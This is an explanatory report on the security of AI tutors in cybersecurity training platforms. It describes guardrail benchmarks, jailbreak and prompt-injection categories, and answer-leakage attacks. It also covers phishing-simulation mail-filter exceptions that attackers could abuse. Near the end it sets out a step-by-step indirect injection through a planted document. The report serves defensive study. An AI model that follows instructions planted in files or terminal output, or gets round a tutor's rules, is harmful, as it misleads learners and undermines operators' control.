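# Security of AI platforms that teach cybersecurity: how they can be compromised, misused and protected

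## What an AI security-training platform consists of

An AI security-training platform teaches cybersecurity and uses AI models to tutor learners, write exercises, simulate attacks or assess learners' work. Most of the teaching is practical. A learner gets a machine with a known weakness, breaks into it and retrieves some secret text, the "flag", to prove it. Teachers call this format Capture the Flag, after the hacking contests it comes from. Universities and companies ran such exercises for years before language models could help with them. Exercises now often include a chatbot, sometimes with a view of the learner's screen.

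Designs vary a good deal. *CyberMentor* (Wang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) describes a chatbot for cybersecurity students that looks up course and career documents and picks specialised tools, such as a solver for cryptography problems. The company Hack The Box has a coach that explains, summarises and sets quizzes on whatever page a learner is reading, according to its *HTB Coach and multilingual translation are now live on HTB Academy*. It also runs a range where AI agents and people face the same kinds of test side by side, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*. *Enabling Cyber Security Education through Digital Twins and Generative AI* (Barletta, Bavaro and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Bari, proposes combining "digital twins" (software replicas of real systems) with a kit of common attack tools and language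 models as mentors, though the design is at an early stage.

An AI security-training platform has four main parts: an AI model with its instructions, the data the model learns from or reads, the practice labs, and the control layer that runs everything else.

### The model and its instructions

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Security-training companies can rent one. Immersive (2026), a commercial platform, uses OpenAI's GPT models for its in-lab assistant and its exercise builder. Skillable (2026), which hosts labs for other organisations, runs its AI Mentor through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

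The operator adapts a rented model mainly through a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. The model receives those instructions and the learner's words as one stream of text, with no hard barrier between them. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is hidden in material the model reads, such as a file or a web page. A user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules is usually called jailbreaking.

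Operators therefore add guardrails, filters that check what goes into or comes out of a model. Immersive uses ready-made ones from Amazon, Google and OpenAI. A guardrail's bypass rate is the share of attack attempts it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks. False positives are a bigger worry on a hacking course than on most services because a student's question about breaking into a database looks much like a criminal's.

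Some tutors can also act in the learner's lab. With the learner's permission, Skillable's Mentor takes screenshots of the lab, silently when a question needs them, and offers buttons that run a command there only when the learner clicks. However, a beginner who has asked for help is poorly equipped to judge the command.

### The data

Training sets the internal numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. Retrieval gives the model documents to read when a user asks a question, without changing the model itself. Wang and colleagues split curriculum guidelines, a certification guide and a university catalogue into overlapping pieces and store each piece as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a student asks a question, the software finds the pieces closest to it in meaning and adds them to the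 prompt. Data poisoning means planting harmful material in the data a model is trained on or retrieves from. An operator who finds a poisoned document in a retrieval store can delete it, but the effects of poisoned training data stay in the model until someone retrains or replaces it.

Customers supply data too. Someone building an exercise on Immersive can upload a document such as their employer's security policy. The whole file goes to OpenAI, and both companies keep it for up to 30 days.

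Learners' activity is another source, and a sensitive one. TryHackMe, a large commercial training platform, has told its users that it never used their data to train any AI model. NoScope, an AI service that probes web applications for weaknesses, advertises that "millions of user journeys from TryHackMe" inform its agent, with users' explicit consent. Both statements could be true, since an agent can read records without being trained on them, but a learner would find it hard to tell from them what happened to a particular session.

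### The practice labs

A practice lab is a deliberately vulnerable machine, application or network that learners are allowed to attack. A cyber range is a large practice lab that imitates a whole organisation's network.

Operators usually build labs from virtual machines (complete simulated computers) or containers (isolated compartments that share one operating system). Containers need far less computing power. *DOJO* (Nelson and Shoshitaishvili, 2024) describes the software behind pwn.college, Arizona State University's public hacking course, and reports that a single 40-core server supported more than 10,000 registered users and 250 simultaneous users. But every container depends on the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a learner escape the container. *DOJO* acknowledges that a Linux feature the platform enables for networking exercises has caused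 serious kernel vulnerabilities in the past. For exercises that attack the kernel itself, the platform starts a virtual machine inside the container.

Labs in a rented cloud have a different weak point: the cloud role, an identity attached to a machine that determines which other resources it may use. If the role grants too much access, anyone who breaks into the practice machine, as the exercise intends, can also reach resources outside the exercise. Immersive describes several precautions: minimal permissions, AI access keys that work only from the lab's own network address, and proxies that limit which websites a lab can reach. These are the company's own descriptions, not the results of an outside test.

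### The control layer

The control layer is the part of the platform that learners may not attack. It consists of accounts, billing, lab management and records. On pwn.college it tracks who has solved what and generates a different flag for each learner and challenge, so a shared flag identifies the person who shared it. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili explain that instructors can also watch and control a student's desktop, log in to the student's workspace and read the files there. They tell students this at the start of the course. Anyone who stole an instructor's account could do the same things.

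The control layer can also be close to the labs. An operator who follows pwn.college's published installation instructions starts the whole system as one container with elevated rights over the host machine. The administrator password is "admin" until the operator changes it.

Some platforms also keep records of users' conversations with the AI. According to *HTB Coach and your data*, Hack The Box keeps a separate, access-restricted log of conversations with its coach that can identify the user, which it uses to detect misuse. Skillable records every conversation with its Mentor, including screenshots. It is unclear how long Skillable keeps these records, because the terms it published in August 2026 have an unfilled placeholder for the retention period.

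### One question's path through SENSAI

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or commands pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The people who run pwn.college have documented their AI tutor, SENSAI, in enough detail to trace the boundaries that a single question crosses. *SENSAI* (Nelson, Doupé and Shoshitaishvili, 2025) describes the original design, and *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that 309 students used in a course in spring 2025.

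Suppose a student has written a short program in assembly language, gets an error and opens the chat window to ask why.

1. The question goes from the student's browser to pwn.college's servers. This is the first trust boundary, and almost anyone can stand on the far side of it. Nelson, Wasinger and colleagues (2026), in *Open Cybersecurity Education*, count more than 50,000 people who had solved at least one challenge by November 2025, only about a tenth of them from the university.
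2. The platform gathers the student's working context. Monitoring tools in the Linux kernel record what the terminals display and which files change. The latest saved file and the terminal history now cross from the lab, where hostile code is part of the coursework, into the control layer.
3. The platform joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new question, the file and the terminal history into one request. Nothing crosses a network here, but text the operator wrote and text the operator cannot vouch for become a single input.
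4. The request leaves the university for an outside company, OpenAI, whose model GPT-4o processes it.
5. The answer returns in two pieces, a "thinking" passage that the platform hides from the student and a response that it displays. The platform is now accepting text from a model that has just read untrusted input.
6. The student tries the advice in the lab. Whatever the terminal prints as a result goes out with the next question.

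The second step is unusual because an ordinary chatbot receives only what a user types or attaches, while SENSAI sends the file and terminal history by default. Students could switch this off but rarely did. The added context is meant to improve the tutoring. Nelson and colleagues found that the median student solved the challenge 3 minutes 55 seconds after the last exchange when the terminal or files had changed before every message, compared with 7 minutes 20 seconds when there was no such context. The comparison was not controlled, and students who keep working between questions may already be closer to the answer. The terminal history also includes whatever a challenge program prints, and outside instructors can host their own challenges on pwn.college, so a challenge author could in principle write to the tutor without the student typing anything.

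Tompkins and colleagues state that they disabled training on the data sent to the tutor's model, and that the context came from a container which held no student data and existed only during the attempt. Personal data could still reach the model. In the design that Nelson and Shoshitaishvili describe, the student's home directory persists from one challenge to the next, with old solutions and personal scripts in it. Students can also type personal details into the chat. To classify all 142,526 questions from consenting students, Tompkins and colleagues also submitted them, with the context and the tutor's replies, to a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2.

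SENSAI has no access to solutions. An answer key would have made it a better tutor, but Nelson and colleagues left it out because they assumed that students on a security course would try to jailbreak anything that held hidden information. They also used neither retrieval nor fine-tuning, mostly because of cost and availability, and this removes two routes for data poisoning. They published the system prompt in full, so an attacker would gain little by extracting it. However, a model that can solve an exercise unaided can still give the answer away, and the only safeguard against this is the instruction to guide rather than tell.

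SENSAI is a fairly simple case. Immersive's assistant adds retrieval and Skillable's Mentor adds commands, and each addition creates crossings that SENSAI does not have.

### Where attacking is homework and where it is an offence

A training platform cannot forbid hacking outright as most online services do. TryHackMe's (2026) acceptable use policy, which took effect on 28 August, allows users to attack its labs ("Attacking them is what you are here to do.") but puts the platform around them off limits, including the websites, accounts, billing, programming interfaces, lab management and other customers' data. Anyone who wants to test those must follow the company's vulnerability disclosure policy or get written permission first.

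Learners may not break out of a container or virtual machine, reach the management network, touch another user's lab or route traffic from a lab to the internet. These are mostly things a good student would think to try next. Anyone who leaves a lab by accident should stop, disconnect and report it. Anyone who escapes on purpose loses their account immediately and permanently.

Misuse is harder to spot on a security-training platform than elsewhere because learners are supposed to practise attacks. A bank can treat an unexpected port scan (a sweep for open network services) as a warning sign in itself. On TryHackMe, the same scan is coursework if it targets the learner's assigned machine but a serious breach if it targets the next address, so a monitoring system has to judge by the target more than by the technique. TryHackMe logs network activity inside labs, along with logins, lab launches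 and flag entries.

The policy also lets learners ask an AI assistant to explain a concept, unless the exercise or exam forbids it, but bars them from giving an AI agent their account credentials and letting it work through the material. TryHackMe's *How AI is changing the way we learn cybersecurity* describes the platform's own AI tutor, Echo, which summarises complex output and suggests other approaches.

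### Two senses of the risk

People who call these platforms risky can mean two things. One is dual use, which means that the same knowledge or tool can serve both defence and attack. A learner can use a technique from a lesson on a stranger's server, or attack others from the platform's own machines. TryHackMe prohibits both, but it admits about its ban on doing harm with skills learned on the site: "We cannot enforce this by technical means." The Bari toolkit raises the same issue because Barletta and colleagues set out to make tools such as a network scanner and an email spoofer usable by people with less experience.

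The other is that someone turns the platform against its users and customers, leaking learners' records or employers' confidential documents. A system's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put data in, take data out or run code. On these platforms it includes the chat window, uploaded files, retrieved documents, the labs, staff accounts and the link to the model's provider.

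Some failures belong to both categories. A practice lab left open to the internet gives an outsider a machine to attack others from and perhaps a way into the company that owns it. Isolation helps in either case. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted in Help Net Security's *What happens when penetration testing goes virtual and gets an AI coach*, recommends strict limits on traffic leaving the practice environment and filters that block step-by-step exploit recipes. The traffic limits interfere little with training, but the filters would block a good part of the syllabus and wouldn't protect against a stolen instructor account.

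## Who would attack a training platform, and what they would gain

Threat analysts study a system's design to work out what it holds, who would want it, and what the easiest way in would be. They can find a weakness before anyone has exploited it, but this method can't show how often attackers try. Little of this work concerns training platforms. *Cybersecurity of Cyber Ranges* (Noponen, Parssinen and Salonen, 2022) called the relevant literature "very limited".

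In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, a more recent study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) had five language models draft security requirements for a cyber range. They gave the models a description of the range, its security goals and the needs of eight stakeholder groups. The team merged the 84 drafts into 27 requirements, which five security experts rated. The experts called a requirement necessary in 133 of 135 ratings, but they found the way to test it clear in only 60. The team did not try the requirements on a working range. Both studies are more relevant to the labs and the control layer than to the AI tutor.

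### Five kinds of attacker

Five kinds of attacker have a plausible reason to try:

| Attacker | What they want | Likely way in |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Full solutions, flags, better marks | The chat window |
| Criminal | Personal data, employers' documents, a ransom, a route to customers' inboxes | Stolen staff accounts, unpatched servers |
| State | Names and weaknesses of people who defend important networks, copies of those networks | The control layer, or a range that imitates a real organisation |
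| Insider | Learners' records, exam content, other users' work | Access they already have |
| Rival company | Exercises, the tutor's instructions, records of how learners solve problems | An ordinary paid account |

Security researchers also use ranges. Takaronis and colleagues want controls on exported data, partly to stop researchers' private tools and newly found vulnerabilities from leaking. A criminal or a state could use an undisclosed vulnerability immediately.

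Research on AI tutors describes students as attackers in the most detail. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) assumes a student who can type to the tutor but can't see its instructions or settings, and who mainly wants complete solutions to programming exercises. The student may also try to make the tutor confirm an answer, or manipulate the conversation to gain extra privileges. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) includes an attack specific to teaching, in which the student deliberately gives a wrong answer so the tutor will correct it.

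This picture only partly fits a security course. The first of these papers leaves out data poisoning and instructions hidden in retrieved documents because a student facing a deadline is not a professional attacker. That is reasonable for an ordinary programming class, but students on a hacking course may be learning those techniques. The paper's assumptions also don't fit SENSAI, which has public instructions and reads the terminal.

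Five features might make a security-training platform a better target than an ordinary learning site. The evidence for them is uneven.

### Attacks that look like coursework

Learners send hostile traffic all day, such as the port scans on TryHackMe, and this gives a real intruder some cover.

Good network design removes much of this cover. Takaronis and colleagues require a range to separate its management network from exercise traffic and to monitor its own components continuously. On a range built that way, no exercise traffic should reach the management network, so even one scan there should raise an alarm. An intruder can hide only inside the labs. Intruders have more cover where an operator runs everything on one machine, as in pwn.college's standard installation.

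A student on a course about attacking language models may paste a malicious prompt into the chat and ask how it works, and the text can be identical to an attack on the AI tutor. A chat window has no equivalent of a network address, so a monitoring system has only the words to indicate what the student intends. This makes attacks harder to tell from coursework in a chat than on a network.

### Records of who fails

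Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people reveal passwords or open something harmful. Many employers send staff simulated phishing emails and record who clicks. A thief with those records would seem to have a list of the easiest people to fool.

There is some evidence that certain people fall for phishing repeatedly. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain and colleagues (2021) followed 14,733 employees who each received up to eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. About a third clicked at least once, and 1,448 people, roughly a tenth, clicked at least twice. One person fell for six of the eight. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, cites earlier work in which people who had failed five or more simulations in two years kept failing more often than their colleagues, even after intensive training.

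But a large share of staff will click eventually. In their own trial, Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. 56% of employees failed at least once, 25.9% at least twice and 3.5% at least four times. Avoiding one email was a weak predictor of avoiding the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) likewise cites evidence that susceptibility depends on the situation and the organisation as well as on stable personal traits.

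A stolen list therefore gives an attacker only a modest advantage. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% of recipients fell for an email about a change to vacation policy, so an attacker with no list could have expected about 31 clicks per hundred messages. Targeting the roughly 690 people who failed four or more times would let the attacker send fewer messages, with less risk that someone reports one. The record of which emails worked may be more useful than the names, since only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake Outlook password notice. However, Ho and colleagues published these rates, so attackers can learn in general which kinds of email work without stealing the record.

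Takaronis and colleagues include learners' performance in the data that a range should encrypt and restrict by role. A company's records might show an attacker that nobody on its security team has passed a module on cloud logging, which would suggest where an attack could go unnoticed. But the team might equally have skipped the module because it already knew the subject, and none of the phishing studies tests whether skill records predict anything. An attacker would learn more from a range that copies the company's real network. Noponen and colleagues warn that someone could study the copy to find weaknesses in the original.

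The records can also do harm even if they have no predictive value. Daniel Solove, a law professor writing for his training company TeachPrivacy, notes that phishing-test results can embarrass people and damage their careers, and that lawyers suing over a data breach might seek the results. An attacker could therefore use them for extortion.

### Exceptions in customers' mail filters

A simulated phishing email resembles a real one closely enough that a good mail filter should block it, so the customer has to make an exception. Microsoft's *Configure the advanced delivery policy for third-party phishing simulations* explains how to do this for Microsoft 365 email.

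An administrator enters at least one sending domain and the IP address of at least one sending server. The domain can be the one on the message's "envelope", which the sender fills in, or the one that cryptographically signed the message. An incoming message must match one domain and one address on the list, but the two needn't belong to the same supplier. If a customer uses two suppliers, a message with the first supplier's domain sent from the second supplier's server will pass.

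When a message matches:

- The spam and phishing filters take no action, and the later sweep that removes phishing from inboxes ignores it.
- The service does not block its links when an employee clicks, or open its attachments in a test environment first.
- The system raises none of its default alerts.
- If an employee uses Outlook's report button, no alert or investigation follows. If an administrator submits the message to Microsoft, an automatic reply explains that it belongs to a simulation and is not a real threat.

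The last effect undermines the training, because an employee can spot the attack, report it correctly and still not trigger an alert. Malware filtering stays on, so an attacker would do better with a link to a fake login page than with an infected file.

An attacker can easily find out what to imitate, because Phishing Tackle's *Allowlisting via Microsoft Advanced Delivery* lists the domain and the two server addresses that the company's customers need to enter. Sending from those addresses is much harder, because mail servers exchange messages in both directions before they accept an email, and the replies go to the address's real owner. The attacker would need to control the supplier's server or an account that can send any email through it. But one such break-in could let the attacker reach every customer that has made the exception, which is a good reason to attack the training company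 rather than its customers one by one.

Some settings that let simulated phishing emails through also make real attacks easier. xorlab, a maker of email-security software, warns that a message matching its simulation list skips all other threat analysis, and that an attacker can forge the sender's address, the domain and two other identifying values. It recommends matching on the server's IP address. Microsoft cautions customers against listing their own or a third party's relay servers to work around certain routing problems, because anyone on the internet who impersonated the simulation domain could then get past the spam filter. Cisco tells customers to put simulation senders under a trusted policy that by default leaves virus checks on and turns spam checks off. KnowBe4, a large security-training company, recommends a setting that lets its mail server imitate any domain without triggering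 Microsoft's checks for forged senders. This makes tests realistic, but someone who took over the server could imitate any domain in the same way.

Administrators make mistakes with these rules. During two months of the trial at UC San Diego Health, a faulty exception led Microsoft's filter to quarantine nearly all the simulated emails for one group of employees. Staff can notice when an exception is too narrow because the test emails go missing, but an exception that is too wide causes no visible trouble until someone abuses it.

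There is little evidence of such abuse. IRONSCALES's *The Phishing Simulation Platform That Powered a Real Attack* describes a real phishing email sent to a healthcare organisation. The fake login page loaded its images from storage belonging to CanIPhish, a company that sells phishing simulations. IRONSCALES, which sells email security, could not say whether the attacker had broken into the storage or just linked to public files. The email was sent through an unrelated delivery service, and nothing in the account shows that a filter exception for simulations let it in. IRONSCALES also describes a forged email that reached an inbox after failing every authentication check, which it attributes to a mail filter exception that was not for simulations.

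The mechanism is well documented, though neither case shows an attacker using it from start to finish. It matters only for platforms that send simulated phishing, because a site that offers only hacking labs needs no exception. Customers can reduce the exposure by limiting each exception to an authorised campaign and its dates, as IRONSCALES advises. Microsoft labels all messages that an exception lets through, so an administrator can search for them afterwards.

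### Learners in sensitive jobs

Some ranges train people who do sensitive work. *Human-Computer Interaction Considerations When Developing Cyber Ranges* (2020) gives the US Department of Defense's range as a military example, and *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024) describes a commercial range for government agencies and the teams that protect critical infrastructure. The accounts on such a range show who guards important systems and what they have practised.

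A state might want to change the records as well as read them. Solove quotes a US Department of Homeland Security official who argued that a person who fails every phishing test should not hold a top-secret clearance. That was an opinion, not policy, but if an employer adopted it, a state could get a capable person dismissed by altering a few test results.

The argument is weaker for students who might hold such a post one day. An attacker who stole the accounts of a large public course such as pwn.college would have no good way to tell which learners will hold important jobs in ten years. The attacker could find job titles and certificates on public career profiles with far less effort. Records of skill also go out of date. Ho and colleagues review studies in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their starting level within four or five months of training. No source here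 follows learners into later jobs, so the claim that a platform gives early access to future officials is plausible but untested.

### Recordings of successful attacks

A detailed lab log can show an attack from the first scan to the flag, including failed attempts, which makes it good training material for an AI system that attacks. *From Promise to Peril* (Abuadbba, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) says that language models struggled to coordinate attacks with several stages. Training them on thousands of examples of people carrying out such attacks would be an obvious remedy. NoScope's advertising about TryHackMe "user journeys" suggests that these records also have commercial value.

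Models have improved since then, and range operators can now produce attack logs without learners. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), one AI agent tries to work its way through an imitation network while another defends it with administrator credentials and monitoring tools. The attacking agent is instructed to save its progress on each machine in a file for its teammates. *Pandora* (2020) had already proposed a range for automated attackers, where attack tools could be tested inside a virtual machine made incompatible with ordinary operating systems so that damage would be less likely to spread.

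Logs from beginners' exercises also have limited value because somebody planted the flaw for learners to find. Abuadbba and colleagues criticise controlled tests of security AI for missing the complexity of live networks, and the same criticism applies to lab logs. The most valuable logs to steal would record skilled people attacking a defended copy of a particular organisation's network. An outsider would find those logs hard to generate.

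### Scoring attacks on educational language models

An operator still has to decide what to fix first. In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) offer a ranking for education in general. They searched three databases for research on attacks against language models published from 2020 to 2024, narrowed the 1,542 results to 60 articles, and added ten more through a manual search. From these 70 articles they drew up a taxonomy of 50 attacks, some on the models and others on the infrastructure around them.

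They then scored each attack with DREAD, a method named after its five criteria:

- **Damage:** how much harm the attack does. Misleading output scores 5, a leak of personal data 7.5 and disrupted operations 10.
- **Reproducibility:** how easily someone can repeat it.
- **Exploitability:** how little skill it takes.
- **Affected users:** how many people it reaches, from one person (2.5) to everyone with a stake in the institution (10).
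- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find the weakness.

Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 10 in steps of 2.5, and the average is the risk score. Four attacks scored highest, at 9.0, which counts as critical. Two are forms of direct prompt injection, which Zahid and colleagues call "adversarial prompt" and "direct injection". The third is token smuggling, in which the attacker splits or encodes forbidden words so that a filter misses them. The fourth is the multi-step jailbreak, a series of prompts that gradually weakens the model's restrictions. Of the rest, 32 attacks rated high and 14 medium.

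The multi-step jailbreak ties for first place only because Zahid and colleagues gave it 10 for reproducibility. Their guide assigns 7.5 to an attack that takes several steps and needs no inside knowledge. With that score, the jailbreak's average would fall to 8.5, putting it in an eleven-way tie for fourth. But the guide also allows a 10 for any attack that needs no inside knowledge, so both scores are defensible.

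To try the method on a security tutor, suppose an outside instructor publishes a challenge whose program prints an instruction for the tutor to give bad advice, and the tutor reads terminal output, as SENSAI does. The scores below are illustrative and do not measure SENSAI or any other tutor.

| Criterion | Illustrative score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 5 | The tutor misleads learners |
| Reproducibility | 10 | Printing the line takes one step and no inside knowledge |
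| Exploitability | 7.5 | The attacker must write a challenge and word the instruction well |
| Affected users | 5 | It reaches the group who try that challenge |
| Discoverability | 7.5 | The attacker must know that the tutor reads the terminal |
| **Average** | **7.0** | **High** |

A score of 7.0 would tie for 28th place among the 50 attacks in the taxonomy, but the same attack would score differently if only the number of affected users changed. Zahid and colleagues choose the highest plausible figure when an attack could reach different numbers of people, and they gave indirect prompt injection in general a 10 for affected users. Using that 10 would raise the example's score to 8.0, which ties for 15th. If the challenge were so obscure that only one learner ever opened it, the score would be 6.5, which is medium and ties for 37th.

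Zahid and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective, that other experts would probably choose differently, and that a specific institution would get different results. They also make an arithmetic error. They write that the score for ransomware, which locks up an organisation's data until it pays, would rise to a critical 9.5 if reproducibility went up to 10, but their own figures give 8.0, which is still only high.

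The score averages five criteria, and three of them (reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability) largely measure how easy an attack is, although Zahid and colleagues describe all five as independent. Ease therefore makes up three fifths of the score. As a result, tricking a model into producing a misleading image scores 8.5 while ransomware scores 7.0, even though ransomware gets the maximum for both damage and affected users. No criterion covers whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, so the ranking is the same whether the attacker is a student or a foreign intelligence service.

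The difficulty scores also assume an ordinary school or university. Zahid and colleagues rate escape from a model's isolated environment at 6.5, partly because it takes specialist skill. On a platform that teaches people to break out of containers, more users have that skill. Raising exploitability by one step, from 5 to 7.5, would move the attack from medium to high.

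## Tests of AI tutors against prompt injection

Zahid and colleagues ranked direct prompt injection highest, but they scored it by judgement and did not attack a tutor. Experiments can measure how often an attack succeeds and how many legitimate questions a defence blocks. The most relevant experiment is Alexandre Cristovão Maiorano's May 2026 benchmark, *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, which compares guardrails for a programming tutor. Its results apply less well to a hacking course because programming students rarely need to ask about attacks.

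### Guardrails for a programming tutor

Maiorano generated 480 synthetic queries with a language model's help and checked them by hand. They comprise 111 legitimate questions, such as a request for a hint on reversing a linked list, and 369 attacks of six kinds:

- **Instruction override:** the student tells the tutor to drop its rules.
- **Role hijacking:** the student gives the tutor a new persona that has no restrictions.
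- **Format bypass:** the student asks for the solution in disguise, for example as a comment in a file.
- **Multi-turn escalation:** the student works up to the request over several messages.
- **Prompt exfiltration:** the student tries to make the tutor reveal its system prompt.
- **Obfuscation:** the student encodes or misspells words that a filter might look for.

Maiorano's own defence has four layers. One compares each query with 30 patterns of suspicious wording. Another wraps the student's code in markers that separate it from the tutor's instructions, and rejects text written to escape them. A third checks the tutor's output and rejects replies with the wrong structure or with hidden web scripts. The fourth monitors each session for repeated attempts, so it blocked nothing in a test that scored each query separately.

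The benchmark also covers two outside products. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small model trained to recognise injections and jailbreaks. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails uses a large language model (GPT-4.1 in this benchmark) to judge each query.

| Defence | Bypass rate | False positive rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching alone | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| All four layers | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
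| Prompt Guard, default setting | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, less sensitive | 40.65% | 0% | about 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, balanced | 0% | 16.22% | about 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive | 2.44% | 0% | about 1.7 s |

The results in the table support other settings better than the four layers, which Maiorano favours because they produce no false positives and almost no delay. Prompt Guard's less sensitive setting also blocked no legitimate questions, and it let fewer attacks through. A student waiting for a chatbot would hardly notice the additional 72 milliseconds. NeMo's permissive setting missed only nine of the 369 attacks.

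However, Maiorano tried these alternative settings on the same 480 queries, so choosing the best one afterwards partly fits the choice to those queries, and it may do less well on new ones. For example, Maiorano chose Prompt Guard's default setting on a separate set of queries to keep false positives to 1% at most, but in the test it blocked four of the 111 legitimate questions (3.6%).

The false positive rates of zero are also uncertain. With no errors in 111 questions, the true rate could be as high as 2.67%, at 95% confidence. Maiorano also adjusted the patterns so that typical student phrases would not trigger them, and no real students had used the tutor yet. None of the sample questions in the paper is about an attack. A security student who asks how to make a model ignore its instructions might trigger several patterns at once.

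The four layers also worked less well in Portuguese, letting through 73.5% of attacks compared with 25.1% in English. They stopped every English attempt at role hijacking but none of the Portuguese ones. About a third of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule. Any platform that answers in several languages, as Hack The Box now does, would have to test its filter in each of them, because students can easily switch languages.

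### Attacks that pass the filter and fail at the tutor

A bypass means only that the query reached the next stage. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that had passed the four layers to GPT-4.1 with a tutor's system prompt. The provider's content filter rejected 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. Pattern-matching software judged the replies, so it could have missed a solution given away subtly. Even so, with the provider's filter and the tutor's instructions in place, far fewer than 46.34% of the attacks succeeded. A platform that teaches cybersecurity may not be able to rely on a provider's filter this way, because the filter could also block coursework.

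*Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, from researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, tests tutors against an attacker who can keep trying. One language model plays a student who wants the answer to a school maths problem. Another plays the tutor, which has the answer and instructions to withhold it. Among the handwritten attacks, the most effective invented a context in which revealing the answer seemed educationally necessary. It worked in 74% of conversations on average across the tutors. Emotional pressure was the least effective, at 47%.

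At first, the simulated student was bad at cheating. When the tutor ran on Qwen-32B, a mid-sized open model, the student gave the correct answer itself in 75% of conversations, usually by following the hints. After the researchers fine-tuned the student on examples of attacks, its success rate against that tutor rose from 4% to 70%.

Two simple defences helped. In one, the tutor writes out its teaching plan before it replies. In the other, a second model checks the reply for the answer and a third rewrites it if necessary. Against the fine-tuned student, planning cut Qwen-32B's leak rate from 70% to 3%, and checking cut it to 4%. The smaller Qwen-7B still leaked in 38% of conversations with planning and 61% with checking. Planning was less effective on programming tasks, where it reduced leaks from 88% to 41%. GPT-5, the only leading commercial model in the study, resisted much better but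 sometimes gave hints that were too revealing.

Most of these tutors are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and unlike SENSAI they held an answer key.

### The same error rates on a real course

In Maiorano's benchmark, 77% of the queries are attacks. The share is far lower in a real course, so a blocked query there is less likely to be an attack. In the SENSAI study, 309 students sent 142,526 queries, and Tompkins and colleagues classed 4,984 of them (3.5%) as direct requests for a solution.

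If those requests stood in for attacks and the other 137,542 queries were legitimate, NeMo at its balanced setting would block all 4,984 attacks. It would also block 16.22% of the legitimate queries, or about 22,300, which is 72 per student. Only 18% of its roughly 27,300 blocks would be correct. On the benchmark's own queries, 95% of its blocks were correct because attacks were so common there.

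| Guardrail | Solution requests stopped | Legitimate queries blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, balanced | 4,984 | about 22,300 | 18% |
| Prompt Guard, default | about 3,070 | about 4,960 | 38% |
| NeMo, permissive | about 4,860 | 0 to 3,670 | 57% to 100% |
| All four layers | about 2,670 | 0 to 3,670 | 42% to 100% |

The ranges in the last two rows reflect uncertainty about a rate of zero. NeMo's balanced rate is also uncertain. Maiorano's 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%, and the share of blocks that are right would be 29% at the low end and 13% at the high end.

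The added delay and expense look bearable. The median student sent 353 queries, so a delay of 1.5 seconds per query adds up to about nine minutes over a semester. Maiorano puts the cost of NeMo's balanced setting at $12.50 per 1,000 queries, which comes to about $1,780 for the whole course. The actual cost would probably be higher because SENSAI attaches a file and terminal history to most questions. Wrongly blocked questions would do more harm, and they may affect the students who most need help. NeMo blocked six of the 21 legitimate questions that Maiorano wrote in the voice of a curious beginner, though that is a small sample.

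A serious weakness of the example is that a request for a solution is not the same as an injection. A student who types "can you just give me the answer?" after 13 rounds of debugging isn't trying to override anything. Tompkins and colleagues saw no systematic attempts to get round the tutor's rules, only frustrated students repeating themselves. If true attacks are rarer than 3.5%, an even smaller share of the blocks would be correct. However, the students had agreed to let researchers read their conversations, which may have discouraged attacks.

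Repeating a request sometimes worked. One student asked for the commands six times, with small variations, until the tutor had revealed enough to solve a cryptography challenge. Tompkins and colleagues examined the tutor's last reply in 379 conversations, mostly about popular and straightforward challenges, and found a solution in 55 of them (14.5%). They think this figure slightly overstates how often the tutor gives solutions away, because students tend to leave once they have the solution.

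Only five of those 55 solutions followed a direct request for a solution. The other 50 followed ordinary questions about a bug, a next step or a piece of code. Those questions would have given a filter on incoming messages nothing to block, so an operator who wants to protect solutions needs to check the tutor's replies.

### Instructions hidden in files, logs and terminal output

Maiorano left indirect injection out of the benchmark partly because tutors mostly read what students write or trusted sources such as textbooks. SENSAI also reads terminal output, some of which comes from an exercise's author. A tutor that reads terminal output during a malware exercise may also read text written by the malware's author.

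Some students learn this attack in class. Feng and Baker-Robinson (2025), in *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum*, describe a course at Portland State University in which students attack an AI agent with two tools, one that looks up documents and one that runs commands on a Linux machine. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker plants a line in a document about a Pokémon character. The line imitates the format in which the agent requests a command.
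2. A user asks an innocent question about the character.
3. The lookup tool returns the document, and its text goes into the agent's working notes.
4. The agent takes the planted line for its own next step and runs the command, which in this exercise only fetches the university's home page.

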